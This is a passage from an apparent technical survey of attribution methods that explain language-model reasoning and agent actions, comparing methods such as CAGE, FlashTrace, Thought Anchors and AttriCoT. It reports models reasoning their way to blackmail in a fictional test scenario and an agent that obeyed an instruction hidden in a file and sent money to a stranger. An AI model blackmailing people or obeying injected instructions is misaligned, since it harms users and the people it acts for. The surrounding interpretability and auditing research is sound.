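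Walker and Ewetz compared CAGE with the usual practice of adding up each sentence's direct scores. CAGE did better in 40 of 40 deletion tests on MorehopQA and a task that required repeating facts from the prompt, by 11% on average and 30% at most. The tests were not independent, since they combined five base methods, two models, two datasets and two closely related measures. Some differences were tiny, such as 0.184 against 0.185. But the advantage held on two smaller models, and CAGE also did better in 40 of 40 tests on school maths problems, by 16% on average.

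CAGE also gave better coverage of the original sentences in 17 of 20 comparisons on the maths problems with inserted distractors. For Qwen 3 4B, it raised coverage from 0.191 to 0.442 for sentence erasure, but only from 0.382 to 0.414 for Integrated Gradients. CAGE adds up many paths, which tends to even out the scores. The coverage measure is biased towards equal credit, so it may favour CAGE.

Setting negative scores to zero hides sentences that made a reasoning step less likely. But when Walker and Ewetz kept the negative scores and skipped the rescaling, the products switched sign along the paths and grew uncontrollably, and key prompt sentences lost their credit. They present the graph as a simplified model of influence rather than a description of the network's internal computation.

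Yuan and colleagues found that adding up all paths can matter a great deal in models that read images. In one example, the evidence was an officer's cap, which affected the answer through reasoning words such as "wearing" and "badge". Of the image's 176 patches, the cap ranked 164th by direct attribution, 51st by its strongest single path and 2nd by the sum of all paths. Across their benchmarks, removing the indirect paths worsened the deletion score from 0.187 to 0.273.

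### How large are the gains?

FlashTrace builds on an older method, Information Flow Routes (IFR), which had the best RISE score among the older methods on each task below. Higher recovery scores are better. The last two datasets have no recovery figures.

| Task | RISE: IFR | RISE: FlashTrace | Recovery: IFR | Recovery: FlashTrace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multi-hop questions (HotpotQA) | 0.074 | 0.033 | 26.8% | 38.4% |
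| Variable tracking, ten steps | 0.153 | 0.143 | 15.5% | 51.4% |
| Retrieving two facts | 0.075 | 0.068 | 47.1% | 48.3% |
| Retrieving eight facts | 0.371 | 0.352 | 1.2% | 7.5% |
| MorehopQA | 0.146 | 0.128 | – | – |
| Competition maths (MATH) | 0.354 | 0.348 | – | – |

The gains are large on HotpotQA and in recovery on variable tracking. On MATH, which requires multi-step reasoning, the RISE score hardly changed. MAS, which also accounts for the size of the scores, improved more, falling from 0.490 to 0.446.

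Retrieving eight facts was the hardest setting. In the top 10% of their rankings, FlashTrace recovered 7.5% of the decisive tokens and AttnLRP recovered 7.6%, both below the 10% expected from a random ranking. The context was 1,024 tokens long, so the top 10% held about 100 tokens. The eight sentences probably contained more, in which case no method could have recovered every decisive token. Pan and colleagues also note that FlashTrace spreads its scores thinly when the evidence is scattered over many tokens.

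The second pass may contribute little to the improvement. With zero, one and three extra passes on MorehopQA, Pan and colleagues measured RISE at 0.127, 0.128 and 0.133, and MAS at 0.209, 0.205 and 0.209. These numbers don't support their claim that the extra pass significantly improves faithfulness. FlashTrace already beat IFR's RISE of 0.146 without it, so on this dataset the gain in RISE came from explaining the answer's tokens together instead of averaging separate attributions. The experiments by Walker and Ewetz and by Yuan and colleagues are better evidence for tracing credit through the reasoning, because they compare the same underlying scores with and without the indirect paths.

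The deletion test may also favour FlashTrace over the older methods because it measures the probability of the reasoning and the answer together. The older methods explained only the answer, while FlashTrace's second pass also explains the reasoning. A fairer test would measure the probability of the same text that the scores explain.

A later re-test with the same examples and model changes the picture for variable tracking. *DeltaTrace* ranked only the tokens of the passage that contained the assignments, leaving out the rest of the prompt. These are the recovery rates for the two tasks where it also used the top 10%:

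| Method | Two steps, three chains: original | Re-test | Four steps, one chain: original | Re-test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IFR | 13.6% | 81.2% | 25.3% | 70.1% |
| AttnLRP | 21.2% | 83.4% | 22.9% | 70.5% |
| FlashTrace | 69.8% | 72.4% | 75.5% | 68.3% |

In the re-test, IFR and AttnLRP went from far behind FlashTrace to slightly ahead of it. This suggests they had already ordered the passage tokens well but ranked other parts of the prompt, such as the question, above them. Someone looking for the relevant part of a document could get a similar benefit by ranking only the document's tokens. The re-test gave FlashTrace three extra passes instead of one, so its scores in the two columns aren't exactly comparable.

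A FlashTrace score measures how much of a token's information reaches the target. Pan and colleagues distinguish this from a direct causal effect. Information can reach a position without changing what the model writes there. They rely on the deletion tests to show that high-scoring tokens also matter causally, so the evidence for that is only as strong as the tests.

### Explaining the reasoning and the answer together

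*DeltaTrace* avoids absorption by applying whole-span attribution to the entire response, including the reasoning. Because the reasoning is part of the output being explained, only prompt tokens can receive credit, and no second pass is needed.

It runs the model twice on the same response, once with the real prompt and once with the tokens to be scored replaced by end-of-sequence tokens. It then works backwards through the network, using the slope between the two runs instead of the gradient at the real input. In the saturation example $1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(1 - x)$, the output rises from 0 to 1 as $x$ goes from 0 to 2, so the slope is ½. Multiplying that by the change in $x$ gives a score of 1, where gradient times input gave 0. When two changing quantities are multiplied together, as attention weights and values are, the method splits their joint effect equally between them. The scores can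 be negative, and they add up to the difference in output between the two runs.

With Qwen3-8B, *DeltaTrace* scored 0.232 on RISE for MATH, better than FlashTrace's 0.349, so FlashTrace's small gain on MATH wasn't due to a lack of room for improvement. *DeltaTrace* also had the best RISE on 10 of 13 tasks. FlashTrace had a better RISE on the other three, which asked for two, four or eight facts stored under different keywords, but with eight facts *DeltaTrace* recovered more of the decisive tokens (13.6% versus 7.7%). The deletion test gives *DeltaTrace* some advantage because both replace tokens with the same end-of-sequence token and measure the same response.

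This target also changes what the scores explain. If a response has 2,000 reasoning tokens and 5 answer tokens, only 5 of the 2,005 log-probabilities in the sum belong to the answer, so the scores mostly explain why the model wrote that particular reasoning. A name in the prompt could score highly just because the model repeated it when restating the problem.

### Absorption across a conversation

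The same thing happens when a model relies on its earlier messages. *Tokengeist* (Tang, Barke and Agarwal, 2026) calls this provenance collapse. In one of its examples, an airline's assistant tells a customer that travel insurance will provide a full refund. This claim depends on the customer's health reason for cancelling and an insurance record the assistant had looked up. The assistant had combined the two in an earlier message. Direct attribution gives the highest score to the message just before the claim. That message confirms the cancellation but contains nothing about insurance.

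The Tokengeist method finds up to three earlier messages with the highest scores and then attributes each of them in the same way. It stops at messages from the user or the system, or after eight levels. When it reaches the result of a tool, such as a database lookup, it continues from the assistant message that requested it. Tokengeist keeps track of the messages it has visited, so it needs at most one attribution per message. Otherwise, the number of attributions could grow exponentially with the number of levels ($3^8$ is 6,561).

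Tang and colleagues tested Tokengeist on 3,592 passages from two collections of conversations. Across four models, direct attribution found 11% to 38% of the original sources, while Tokengeist found 82% to 94%. Recall alone favours Tokengeist because following more links finds more sources, but a measure that also penalises wrong messages improved too. For Llama 3.1 8B with averaged attention weights, it rose from 24.4 to 67.8 out of 100 on the longer conversations.

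Part of this success doesn't depend on information from inside the model. Tang and colleagues also ran Tokengeist with a simple measure of how similar two passages are in meaning. On the longer conversations, the share of original sources it found rose from 39.8% to 76.5%, though it was much worse at identifying the links between messages. Language models also produced the reference answers, and the researchers checked a sample. Those answers record where a message's information appears to come from, but a model may have depended on something else when it wrote the message.

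## Do sentences and reasoning steps work better than tokens?

Scoring sentences or reasoning steps instead of tokens takes far less computation and gives scores that are easier to interpret. Redundancy and interaction are still problems, and researchers also have to decide where one step ends and the next begins.

A single token rarely expresses a premise or a plan. In the pens problem, a high score for the "3" in "3 × 12 = 36" doesn't show whether the model relied on the multiplication or only on the digit. Removing the "3" leaves "× 12 = 36", and the output may change only because the text is broken. Removing the whole sentence leaves text that still reads normally, although the next step, "36 − 5 = 31", then uses a number that hasn't appeared before.

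Analysing sentences takes far less computation than analysing tokens. In *Thought Anchors*, Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025) analysed reasoning texts averaging 4,208 tokens but only 144 sentences. For a text of that length, leave-one-out would take 4,208 runs of the model for tokens and 144 for sentences. Testing every pair would take about 8.9 million runs for tokens and 10,300 for sentences. Walker and Ewetz also built their CAGE graph from sentences to reduce computation. Bogdan and colleagues preferred sentences to paragraphs because a paragraph is more likely to mix several steps.

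### Removing random sets of sentences

Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues (2024), in *ContextCite*, score the sentences of a document that a model has used to answer a question. They want to find the sentences that led the model to write a statement, which may not be the ones that support it. If the model misreads a sentence, that sentence should score highly even though it doesn't back up the answer. The method works as follows:

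1. Keep or remove each sentence at random, with equal probability, so that about half of them remain.
2. Measure the probability $p$ of the original response given the remaining text, and convert it to $\log\frac{p}{1-p}$. This number has no upper or lower limit, so it suits a linear model better than a probability does.
3. Repeat with new random selections, then fit a linear model with one weight per sentence. The weights are the scores.

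In one example, Llama 3 8B answered a question about the weather in Antarctica from a text of 98 sentences, and ContextCite needed only 32 random selections of those sentences. Ordinary regression can't determine 98 weights from 32 measurements, so ContextCite uses LASSO, a version that penalises large weights and sets most of them to zero. This works if only a few sentences matter, which Cohen-Wang and colleagues found was often true for news summaries and factual questions. In the Antarctica example, two sentences were mainly responsible for the answer, and the effect of removing both was about the sum of their separate effects.

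The method is less informative when sentences interact. Suppose we fit the linear model directly to the four rows of the earlier OR table, without the penalty or the conversion. The average output is 1 when token 1 is present and ½ when it is missing, so its weight is ½. For AND, the averages are ½ and 0, so the weight is again ½. The weights, like Shapley values, are the same for OR and AND.

In *What Really Counts?*, Ferrao, Basar and colleagues (2025) applied ContextCite to reasoning steps and the Inseq library to tokens, using Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct on MGSM, a set of school maths problems in several languages. They concluded that the attribution scores overemphasised the final reasoning step, particularly when the answer was wrong. Adding negations and distracting sentences lowered the model's accuracy and made the attributions less coherent.

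Attribution can therefore still assign the credit to the reasoning when it uses larger units. However, the experiment used a very small model, and larger ones may reason differently across languages.

### Resampling everything after a sentence

Bogdan and colleagues looked for "thought anchors", sentences with an unusually large influence on the rest of the reasoning. They used DeepSeek's R1-Distill-Qwen-14B on ten competition maths problems that it solved between 25% and 75% of the time. For each problem they took one correct and one incorrect response, 20 in all. They left out sentences that came after the model had settled on an answer, and used a language model to sort the rest by function, such as planning, recalling a fact or calculating.

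Their main method measures how a sentence $S_i$ changes the final answer:

1. Cut the response just before $S_i$ and let the model write 100 new continuations.
2. Keep only the continuations whose first sentence differs in meaning from $S_i$.
3. Compare their final answers with those from 100 continuations that start after $S_i$.

If $p(a)$ is the share of answer $a$ without the sentence and $q(a)$ is its share with it, the sentence's importance is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between them:

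$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p \,\|\, q) = \sum_a p(a) \log \frac{p(a)}{q(a)}$$

The importance is zero when the answers have the same distribution with and without the sentence. If there are two possible answers, and the right one appears in 80% of continuations with the sentence and 40% without it, the importance is $0.4 \log\frac{0.4}{0.8} + 0.6 \log\frac{0.6}{0.2} \approx 0.38$.

In one problem, the model had to find how many binary digits the base-16 number 66666 has. It first multiplied five digits by four bits each and got 20. The right answer is 19, because the first 6 is 110 in binary, with no leading zero. The model later wrote a sentence proposing to convert the number to decimal instead, and continuations that included this sentence were much more likely to reach 19.

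Earlier studies often stopped the model after each sentence and forced it to answer. That approach misses the turning point, because at that point the model has decided to convert the number but hasn't done it yet. Across the 20 responses, forced answers made calculations look most important, but resampling gave the highest scores to planning and to expressions of uncertainty, including backtracking sentences that begin with "Wait". This is probably because once the model has chosen a plan, it usually carries out the same calculations anyway.

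The other two methods look inside the model. One finds "receiver heads", attention heads that concentrate on a few earlier sentences, and scores each sentence by the attention it gets from them. Planning, uncertainty and checking sentences again scored highest. Switching off the 512 strongest receiver heads, out of the model's 1,920 heads, lowered its accuracy from 64% to 28%, compared with 37% when the researchers switched off 512 other heads from the same layers. When they switched off only 256 heads, the difference was small (49% against 53%).

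The third method blocks all attention to one sentence and measures how the predictions for each later token change. It aims to capture the direct effect of one sentence on another, while resampling captures the total effect. The three methods agreed only weakly:

| Methods compared | Average rank correlation |
|---|---|
| Resampling and receiver heads | 0.22 |
| Resampling and blocked attention | 0.20 |
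| The same, for sentences fewer than five apart | 0.34 |
| Receiver heads and blocked attention | 0.19 |

Bogdan and colleagues consider the agreement between resampling and blocked attention substantial, given that the two measure partly different things and resampling is noisy. The correlations were positive in nearly all the responses. But at a correlation of 0.2, a sentence's rank under one method is a poor predictor of its rank under another.

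The finding about planning and backtracking is better supported than the ranking of individual sentences. It appeared in both the resampling and the receiver-head results, and again with a second model, R1-Distill-Llama-8B, on the same ten problems. But the model's answers to these problems were uncertain, so a change of plan was more likely to change the answer than it would be on easier problems, where every reasonable plan might work.

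Resampling also takes a lot of compute. At 100 continuations per sentence, a response of average length needs about 14,400 continuations, many of them thousands of tokens long.

### A score for every pair of steps

Wei, Belkhiter and colleagues (2026), in *Local Causal Attribution of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, avoid this problem by keeping the response fixed. Their AttriCoT method splits the prompt and response into units, usually sentences in a maths question and blocks separated by blank lines in the response. It removes one unit at a time, runs the language model over the remaining text and records the average log-probability per token of each later unit. For each response unit, it then fits a linear model with one weight for every earlier unit.

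A single run measures a unit's effect on all later units, so the number of runs grows only in proportion to the number of units. With 5 units in the prompt and 95 in the response, 100 runs plus one on the original text are enough to explain all 95 response units. The model generates no new text in these runs, so they take much less compute than generating continuations.

Although the method uses a causal model, its default scores are leave-one-out scores. Each run removes one unit, so the linear model can fit every measurement exactly, and each weight equals the change from removing that unit. A version called AttriCoT-2x adds an equal number of runs that each remove two units.

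Wei and colleagues tested AttriCoT on five datasets and four reasoning models with 8 or 14 billion parameters. They removed up to 20% of the earlier units, highest scores first, and measured how far the log-probability of each later unit fell. These are the results for DeepSeek's R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, where higher is better:

| Dataset | AttriCoT | Thought Anchors, sentence removal | Best ranking by a prompted model |
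|---|---|---|---|
| School maths (GSM8K) | 216.7 | 181.8 | 153.5 |
| Competition maths (MATH500) | 256.1 | 221.3 | 170.1 |
| Questions in 14 subjects (MMLU-Pro) | 264.4 | 228.2 | 178.2 |
| Graduate-level science (GPQA) | 203.0 | 176.0 | 119.1 |
| Logic puzzles (ZebraLogic) | 347.6 | 335.3 | 167.7 |

The middle column shows results for a version of the blocked-attention method that removes the sentence from the text. AttriCoT beat this version in 19 of 20 combinations of model and dataset, by up to 21%. On the logic puzzles, the two were within 4% of each other except with Qwen3-8B. Asking a language model to rank the units worked much worse, even with GPT-OSS-120B, which is far larger than the models under study.

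The test removes units and measures the fall in log-probability. This favours AttriCoT, whose scores measure the same fall for a single unit, so no other ranking can do better on the first removal. The Thought Anchors method instead measures changes in the probabilities of all possible next tokens, so part of AttriCoT's lead may come from measuring the same quantity as the test.

The scores also suggest that the prompt strongly influenced the first steps of a response, then had less influence, and then had more again somewhere past the middle. Wei and colleagues think the model returns to the question to check its answer, but they haven't tested this explanation.

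### Deleting a step or letting the model continue

ContextCite and AttriCoT keep the text they explain fixed, while resampling lets the model write it again. The two approaches can rank the same steps in opposite orders. In the binary-digits example, we would expect something like this:

| Step | Deleted from the fixed text | Model continues without it |
|---|---|---|
| "Maybe I can convert it to decimal" | Small effect, because the conversion is still there | Large effect, because the model may never convert the number |
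| "393216 + 24576 = 417792" | Larger effect on the next line, which uses the total | Small effect, because the model does the sum again |

Deletion is suited to finding which earlier sentences a particular sentence draws on, and resampling to finding where the reasoning could have gone differently. The plan is a better explanation than the sum for why the model got 19 instead of 20.

Even resampling can miss an important idea. If we replace the plan to convert the number, the model may propose the same plan three sentences later and still reach 19. The original sentence then gets a low score, although the answer depends on the plan. Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) deal with this in *Thought Branches* by resampling again each time a similar sentence appears. They define an idea's resilience as the number of attempts needed to get rid of it. They then compute the sentence's importance using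 only continuations in which the idea never returns.

This changed the ranking of sentence types in a test where four models reasoned their way to blackmail in a fictional scenario. All kinds of sentence had fairly similar importance under ordinary resampling, but planning sentences stood out once the ideas were excluded. However, continuations in which an obvious plan never appears may also be unusual in other ways that could affect the outcome.

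Macar and colleagues also tested replacement sentences that might discourage blackmail, such as doubts or ethical concerns. Handwritten sentences and sentences from other contexts had small effects on the final decision, while sentences that the model generated at that point in its own reasoning had much larger effects and in some cases eliminated the blackmail entirely. An experiment that inserts handwritten text can therefore underestimate the importance of a kind of thought, because text that doesn't fit the model's reasoning has little effect.

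### A step can matter and still be replaceable

Reasoning models recover from much cruder edits. In *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?*, von Recum, Girrbach and Akata (2026) edited the reasoning of nine models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters. They used seven kinds of edit, such as adding a wrong step, inserting a false fact or replacing a step with a paragraph from Wikipedia. They made each edit at five points in the reasoning and let the model continue eight times. A model passed if at least five of the eight continuations reached the right answer.

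The models passed nearly every time in most settings, though the smallest did worst and early edits did more damage. After an inserted passage about slavery, one model wrote "Wait, hold on", noted that its problem was about a two-digit number and went back to it. But recovering from inserted Wikipedia text made the reasoning 53% to 665% longer, depending on the model.

Paraphrasing earlier steps without changing their meaning lowered accuracy more consistently than any other edit. After the paraphrase, about 8% of the following sentences expressed doubt, compared with about 15% in normal reasoning, and seven of the nine models wrote shorter reasoning. The wording of a step can therefore affect the outcome separately from its content, and a score for the whole step doesn't show this.

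These results probably overstate how robust the models are, because von Recum and colleagues used only problems that all the models had already solved. But they show why a model may have used a step even if changing that step has little effect on the final answer. If someone changes "3 × 12 = 36" to "3 × 12 = 38", the model may detect the error, redo the multiplication and still answer 31, even though it may well have used the 36 from that step in the original response. Backup attention heads create the same difficulty inside the model.

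Many steps are also unnecessary once the reasoning is complete. In *Reasoning Models Know What's Important, and Encode It in Their Activations*, Nikankin, Tutek and colleagues (2026) tested five reasoning models on two sets of maths problems that the models usually couldn't solve without reasoning. They first cut everything after the point where the model had enough to answer, and deleted steps that gave away the answer by themselves. They then removed further steps one at a time, as long as the model could still reach the right answer and the remaining text stayed reasonably natural to it.

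| How they chose which steps to remove first | Share of steps left at the end |
|---|---|
| Gradient scores | 18% to 31% |
| Random order | 22% to 33% |
| Ranking by Gemini 2.5 Pro | 31% to 43% |

Removing steps in order of gradient score left fewer steps than removing them in random order in nine of ten comparisons, but the differences were small. If a random order works almost as well, the reasoning probably contains several sets of steps that are each enough. Whether a step can be removed then depends on which others are already gone, so its importance depends partly on the rest of the set. Gemini saw only the text and did poorly, which suggests that reading the reasoning is an unreliable way to find the steps the model needs.

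### Noise from restarting the model

Resampling also assumes we can return the model to an earlier point by giving it the saved text. Matteson (2026) tested this assumption in *Re-feeding Is Not Replaying*. As a model writes, the software stores internal vectors for the text so far. When it processes the same text again as a new prompt, it may add the same numbers in a different order, and rounding then makes the new vectors slightly different from the stored ones. If two tokens are almost equally likely, this difference can change which one the model picks, and the text after it may change too.

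Matteson used school maths problems and looked at tokens where the model had nearly chosen something else. Each token's score was the share of continuations that were right with the chosen token minus the share that were right with the runner-up. Matteson calculated each score three times with the same random seeds, twice from the stored vectors and then once from re-fed text. The table shows how often the second and third scores differed in sign (positive, zero or negative) from the first, leaving out tokens that scored zero every time.

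| Model and number of continuations per option | Stored vectors again | Re-fed text |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, 4 | 15.1% | 33.8% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, 8 | 10.4% | 35.7% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, 16 | 23.0% | 36.8% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, 1, no random sampling | 13.8% | 40.2% |
| SimpleRL-Zoo-7B, 4 | 9.1% | 35.4% |
| Phi-4-mini, 4 | 20.8% | 48.6% |

Even an exact repeat gave different results for 9% to 23% of the tokens, and re-feeding the text added another 14 to 28 percentage points. Most of the changes were between zero and a small positive or negative score. With four continuations, one different answer can move a score from 0 to 0.25. With re-fed text, reversals between positive and negative made up at most 6.2%.

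The errors roughly cancelled out, so averages over many tokens are fairly reliable, but lists of critical tokens are not. Matteson made two lists of the tokens that scored at least 0.5 in either direction, one from the first calculation and one from re-fed text. Depending on the setting, 34% to 90% of all the tokens listed were on both lists, compared with 63% to 96% for an exact repeat. All the disagreements disappeared when Matteson switched to software that always does the arithmetic in the same order, which is strong evidence that rounding caused them.

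Matteson measured single tokens with at most 16 continuations, so these percentages don't apply directly to sentences. Thought Anchors used 100 continuations, which should average out more of the noise. But a success rate of 50% still has a standard error of 5 percentage points from chance alone, so small differences between sentences are unreliable however the software restarts the model. Rounding is less of a risk for AttriCoT, because it doesn't generate new text in which a tiny difference could grow.

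### Where one step ends

Scores for sentences or reasoning steps are more meaningful than scores for tokens and take less computation, and removing these larger units does less damage to the text. But the user has to choose where each unit begins and ends, and that choice can change the scores. If the two copies of the payment deadline were in neighbouring sentences, leave-one-out would give each sentence a score of 0, but it would give a single unit containing both a score of 1. Two premises that the model needs together would each score 1 as separate units, and would also score 1 as a single unit.

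Grouping sentences can therefore hide redundancy and interactions within a unit, but not between units. Reasoning models often repeat a result many paragraphs later, too far away for both copies to be sensibly grouped into one step. AttriCoT-2x removes pairs of units but still fits one weight per unit, and those weights can't show that two steps are redundant. Its scores on the removal test were within about 1% of the default version's.

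Practical limits also affect the boundaries between steps. Wei and colleagues merged neighbouring steps when a response had more than 100, because their evaluation needed far more runs than the attribution. A response with 140 steps became 60 single steps and 40 pairs. A pair may score higher than a single step just because it contains more text.

None of these experiments shows that sentence scores are more faithful than token scores on the same test. The stronger argument for sentence scores is that they measure something more useful with a manageable amount of computation. Someone who needs to know which number or name mattered can still score the sentences first, then the tokens in the few highest-scoring ones. For a response of 144 sentences with about 29 tokens each, leave-one-out on all the sentences and then on the tokens of the top five would take about 290 runs.

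## Can attribution explain an agent's action or a model's mistake?

Contrastive attribution is well suited to explaining mistakes because the right answer is an obvious alternative to compare with the wrong one. In *Contrastive Attribution in the Wild*, Tan and colleagues applied it to errors that small Qwen3 models made on four standard benchmarks. On three of the benchmarks, the token maps were informative for most of the errors the team could analyse, but the team could analyse only a minority of the errors.

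### Finding the first wrong token

A failed answer can run to hundreds of tokens, and contrastive attribution needs exactly two: the token where the answer first went wrong and a substitute that would have put it right. Tan and colleagues looked for them as follows:

1. Ask four large language models to name the first wrong token. If at least two agree, a person checks their choice.
2. Look for a substitute among the ten tokens that the failing model ranked highest at that position. If none works, try the top ten of a larger Qwen3 model, and then choose one by hand.
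3. Accept the substitute only if it leads to a correct answer.
4. Keep the pair only if the wrong token's logit exceeds the substitute's by more than 1, which makes the wrong token at least 2.7 times as likely.

AttnLRP then divides the difference between the two logits among the input tokens. A positive score means that a token raised the logit of the wrong choice relative to that of the substitute, and a negative score means the reverse.

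| Benchmark | Failures | Average input tokens | Failures with a clean pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| IFEval (following instructions) | 265 | 54 | 20.8% |
| GAIA2 (agent tasks) | 300 | 12,374 | 17.0% |
| MATH (competition maths) | 91 | 116 | 40.7% |
| EvalPlus (writing code) | 270 | 169 | 19.6% |

The main obstacle was finding a substitute token that worked. None did for about two-thirds of the failures on IFEval and GAIA2, and for over a third on MATH and EvalPlus. On EvalPlus, another 43% had no identifiable first wrong token. So most of these failures can't be traced to a single token that the method can test. A small model may go wrong again right after the correction, and a program built on a bad plan may have no first wrong token.

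### What the maps showed

Two annotators judged whether each map revealed why the model preferred the wrong token. On IFEval, GAIA2 and EvalPlus, it did in most of the clean cases. On MATH, many errors remained unexplained even after Tan and colleagues traced the scores through the model's layers. An appendix covers 57 clean cases from the three benchmarks other than GAIA2, and in 23 of them the token map gave no clue. (The percentages in the table imply about 145 clean cases on those benchmarks, so the 57 may be only part of the sample.)

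One prompt asked for an itinerary for a trip to Japan in Shakespearean style and banned commas. Qwen3-0.6B wrote "In the land of thy golden halls" and then a comma, where "and" would have followed the rule. The word "commas" in the prompt should have had a clearly negative attribution score, since the ban was the reason to avoid one. It had such a score for the larger Qwen3-4B but not for Qwen3-0.6B.

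In one MATH problem, Qwen3-0.6B had to calculate $1.0175^{20}$, which is about 1.415. It correctly wrote "1.4", but then wrote "0" instead of "1". Neither the token map nor the trace through the layers explained the wrong digit. The prompt contained the right numbers, and the error arose in the network's internal arithmetic. Tan and colleagues think that explaining it would require attribution to single neurons.

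The layers did help in a case between these two. The model had to repeat a request word for word and then give product names in double angle brackets. After repeating the request, it wrote "First" instead of the opening brackets. The token map showed that the earlier "First" supported the error and the brackets opposed it, but not why "First" scored 5.25 logits higher. The trace showed the brackets ahead at layer 16, then "First" overtaking them after large gains at layers 18, 20 and 23. This locates the mistake in the network but doesn't explain why those layers raised the score of "First" so much.

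The most common diagnosis on all four benchmarks was that the model gave too little weight to relevant tokens. This nearly restates the error, since a model that writes a comma despite a ban has by definition given the ban too little weight. An attribution map adds information only if it shows which words got too little weight or which others outweighed them. Tan and colleagues also found that total scores became more negative in larger models, which corrected most of the errors. This is partly arithmetic, because AttnLRP scores add up to roughly the logit difference, which is negative whenever the model prefers the right token.

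The verdicts also depended on who made them. Before discussing their definitions, the annotators agreed on 71% of IFEval cases, 50% of MATH cases and 47% of EvalPlus cases. Afterwards, they agreed on 88% of 34 EvalPlus cases.

A masking test gives firmer evidence. In 60 failures, hiding an average of 1.7 of the highest-scoring tokens stopped the model from producing its wrong token, compared with 3.7 when plain gradients were used to rank the tokens. But the model may then produce another wrong token, and the test had no random ranking for comparison.

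Informative maps covered only between a tenth and a fifth of all IFEval failures (more than half of 20.8%). The models were also very small, and Tan and colleagues switched off their reasoning on every benchmark except GAIA2. In a check on 21 IFEval cases, switching reasoning on left the annotations unchanged in 16. These prompts averaged only 54 tokens, so the check provides little evidence about long chains of thought.

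### One action, several questions

An agent's history contains instructions, user messages, tool calls and tool results, and can run to thousands of tokens. Zhang and colleagues found in their search for hidden passwords that irrelevant text receives more of the credit as a prompt grows. Studies of agents therefore usually score whole steps, such as one message or one tool call. Researchers still have to choose which part of the action the scores should explain.

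*Auditing Agent Actions Through Query-Conditioned Attribution* (Liu, Venkateswaran and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an airline's assistant that cancels a flight by calling the tool `cancel_reservation` with a booking ID. The airline's policy explains why the assistant called that tool, while the user's message explains which booking it cancelled. A single ranking can put either the policy or the message first, but not both, so its top result will be the wrong answer to one of the two questions. Attributing the whole action doesn't help, because its log-probability is a sum over the tokens of both the tool's name and the ID.

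Their solution is to make the question part of the input. Their benchmark, A³Bench, has 1,396 questions about actions by two models, GPT-4.1 and Qwen3.5-9B. The actions come from simulated customer service and from tests in which a document or message hides a malicious instruction. There are four kinds of question: which policy governed an action, where a value came from, how an earlier failure led to an action, and what led to an unsafe action. The median history has 23 steps, and the source is typically five steps before the action.

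Each question in the benchmark has one source and may have intermediate steps that carry the source's influence forward. In one unsafe case, a user asked an agent to update an address using a file. The file also told the agent to send money to a stranger and mention the user's music subscription. The agent searched the transaction history, found a payment of 50 for Spotify and sent that amount. The benchmark treats the file as the source and the search as intermediate evidence, although the amount came from the search.

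GPT-5.6 drafted these answers and people checked them. Reviewers flagged 17.6% of the questions because another source was also plausible, then settled on one source by discussion.

### Using a stand-in for the acting model

Companies often build agents on closed models, which don't give outsiders access to gradients. Liu and colleagues calculate the gradients on a small open model that reads the same history:

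1. Write an alternative to the action that leaves out the part in question. For the booking ID, the alternative is to act without committing to that ID. For the policy, it is to hold off and continue meeting any conditions the policy sets.
2. Show the stand-in model the history and offer the real action and the alternative as options A and B. The target is the logit of the real action's letter minus that of the other. Swap the letters, repeat, and average the two results.
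3. Take the gradient of the target with respect to each token's embedding and add up the absolute values of its entries. Call the sum $a_i$.
4. Increase the score of tokens whose embeddings resemble those of the words in the question, then combine the scores within each step.

The score of a step $h$ with $n$ tokens is

$$\sigma(h) = \frac{1}{\sqrt{n}} \sum_{i \in h} a_i\, e^{R_i/\tau}$$

where $R_i$ is the similarity between token $i$ and the question, and $\tau$ controls how much the similarity counts. Suppose one token has a gradient of 2 and a similarity of 0.3, and another has 3 and 0.1. With $\tau = 1$, they score 2.7 and 3.3, so the larger gradient wins. With $\tau = 0.1$, the value chosen for two of the three stand-ins, they score 40 and 8. A token can therefore rank highly mainly because it resembles the question, even if the stand-in's choice was less sensitive to it.

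The attribution scores do change with the question. In 40 histories, Liu and colleagues kept the action the same but asked a different kind of question about it. They rated each ranking 1 if the correct source came first, ½ if it came second, and so on, then averaged the ratings. The correct source for the original question averaged 0.671 under that question and 0.355 under the new one. The correct source for the new question averaged 0.695 under the new question.

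Scoring a history takes two forward passes and one backward pass, compared with about 41 forward passes for leave-one-out over steps. The full system uses three stand-ins with 2 or 3 billion parameters. If all three rank the same step first, the system returns that step. Otherwise, a 4-billion-parameter language model reads the history and picks from the stand-ins' top-three lists. The stand-ins agreed on the top step for only 38% of the questions, so in most cases the language model made the final choice by reading the text.

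Liu and colleagues tested the system on 1,041 questions about GPT-4.1's actions and compared it with larger models that simply read the history and named the source. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was the best of those models.

| Question | Full system | Claude Sonnet 4.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Which policy governed the action? | 85.9% | 54.3% |
| Where did this value come from? | 36.5% | 67.7% |
| How did an earlier failure lead to the action? | 41.6% | 22.2% |
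| What led to the unsafe action? | 94.8% | 98.8% |
| All questions | 64.5% | 60.4% |

The system's overall lead is small, and the 95% confidence intervals overlap (61.2% to 67.8% and 57.3% to 63.6%). Without the questions that reviewers flagged, the system still led by 70.4% to 67.9%. But when those questions were excluded and each kind of question counted equally, Claude led slightly, by 66.4% to 65.0%. A stronger model might also do better at simply reading the history. The system's clearer advantages are its large lead on policies and its low compute use.

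In nearly three-quarters of its errors about where a value came from, the system chose a later mention of the value instead of the first. In one case, an agent changed a customer's address to one with the ZIP code 77242. The code first appeared in an old order at step 12, but the system chose step 17, where the agent had used it to update another order. Neither the gradient nor similarity to the question indicates which mention came first. Letting the 4-billion-parameter model choose every time, even when the stand-ins agreed, raised accuracy on these questions from 36.5% to 45.1%. Giving the model longer lists raised accuracy to 51.5%.

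The same system can look for the step that made an agent fail. On Who&When, a benchmark of failed runs by teams of agents, it found the exact step in 23.8% of automatically generated cases and 15.5% of hand-crafted ones. Three methods that prompted GPT-4o reached at most 16.6% and 8.8%. Random guessing scored 19.1% on the automatically generated cases, which is higher than all three prompting methods and 4.7 points lower than the system.

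### The visible record and the model's computation

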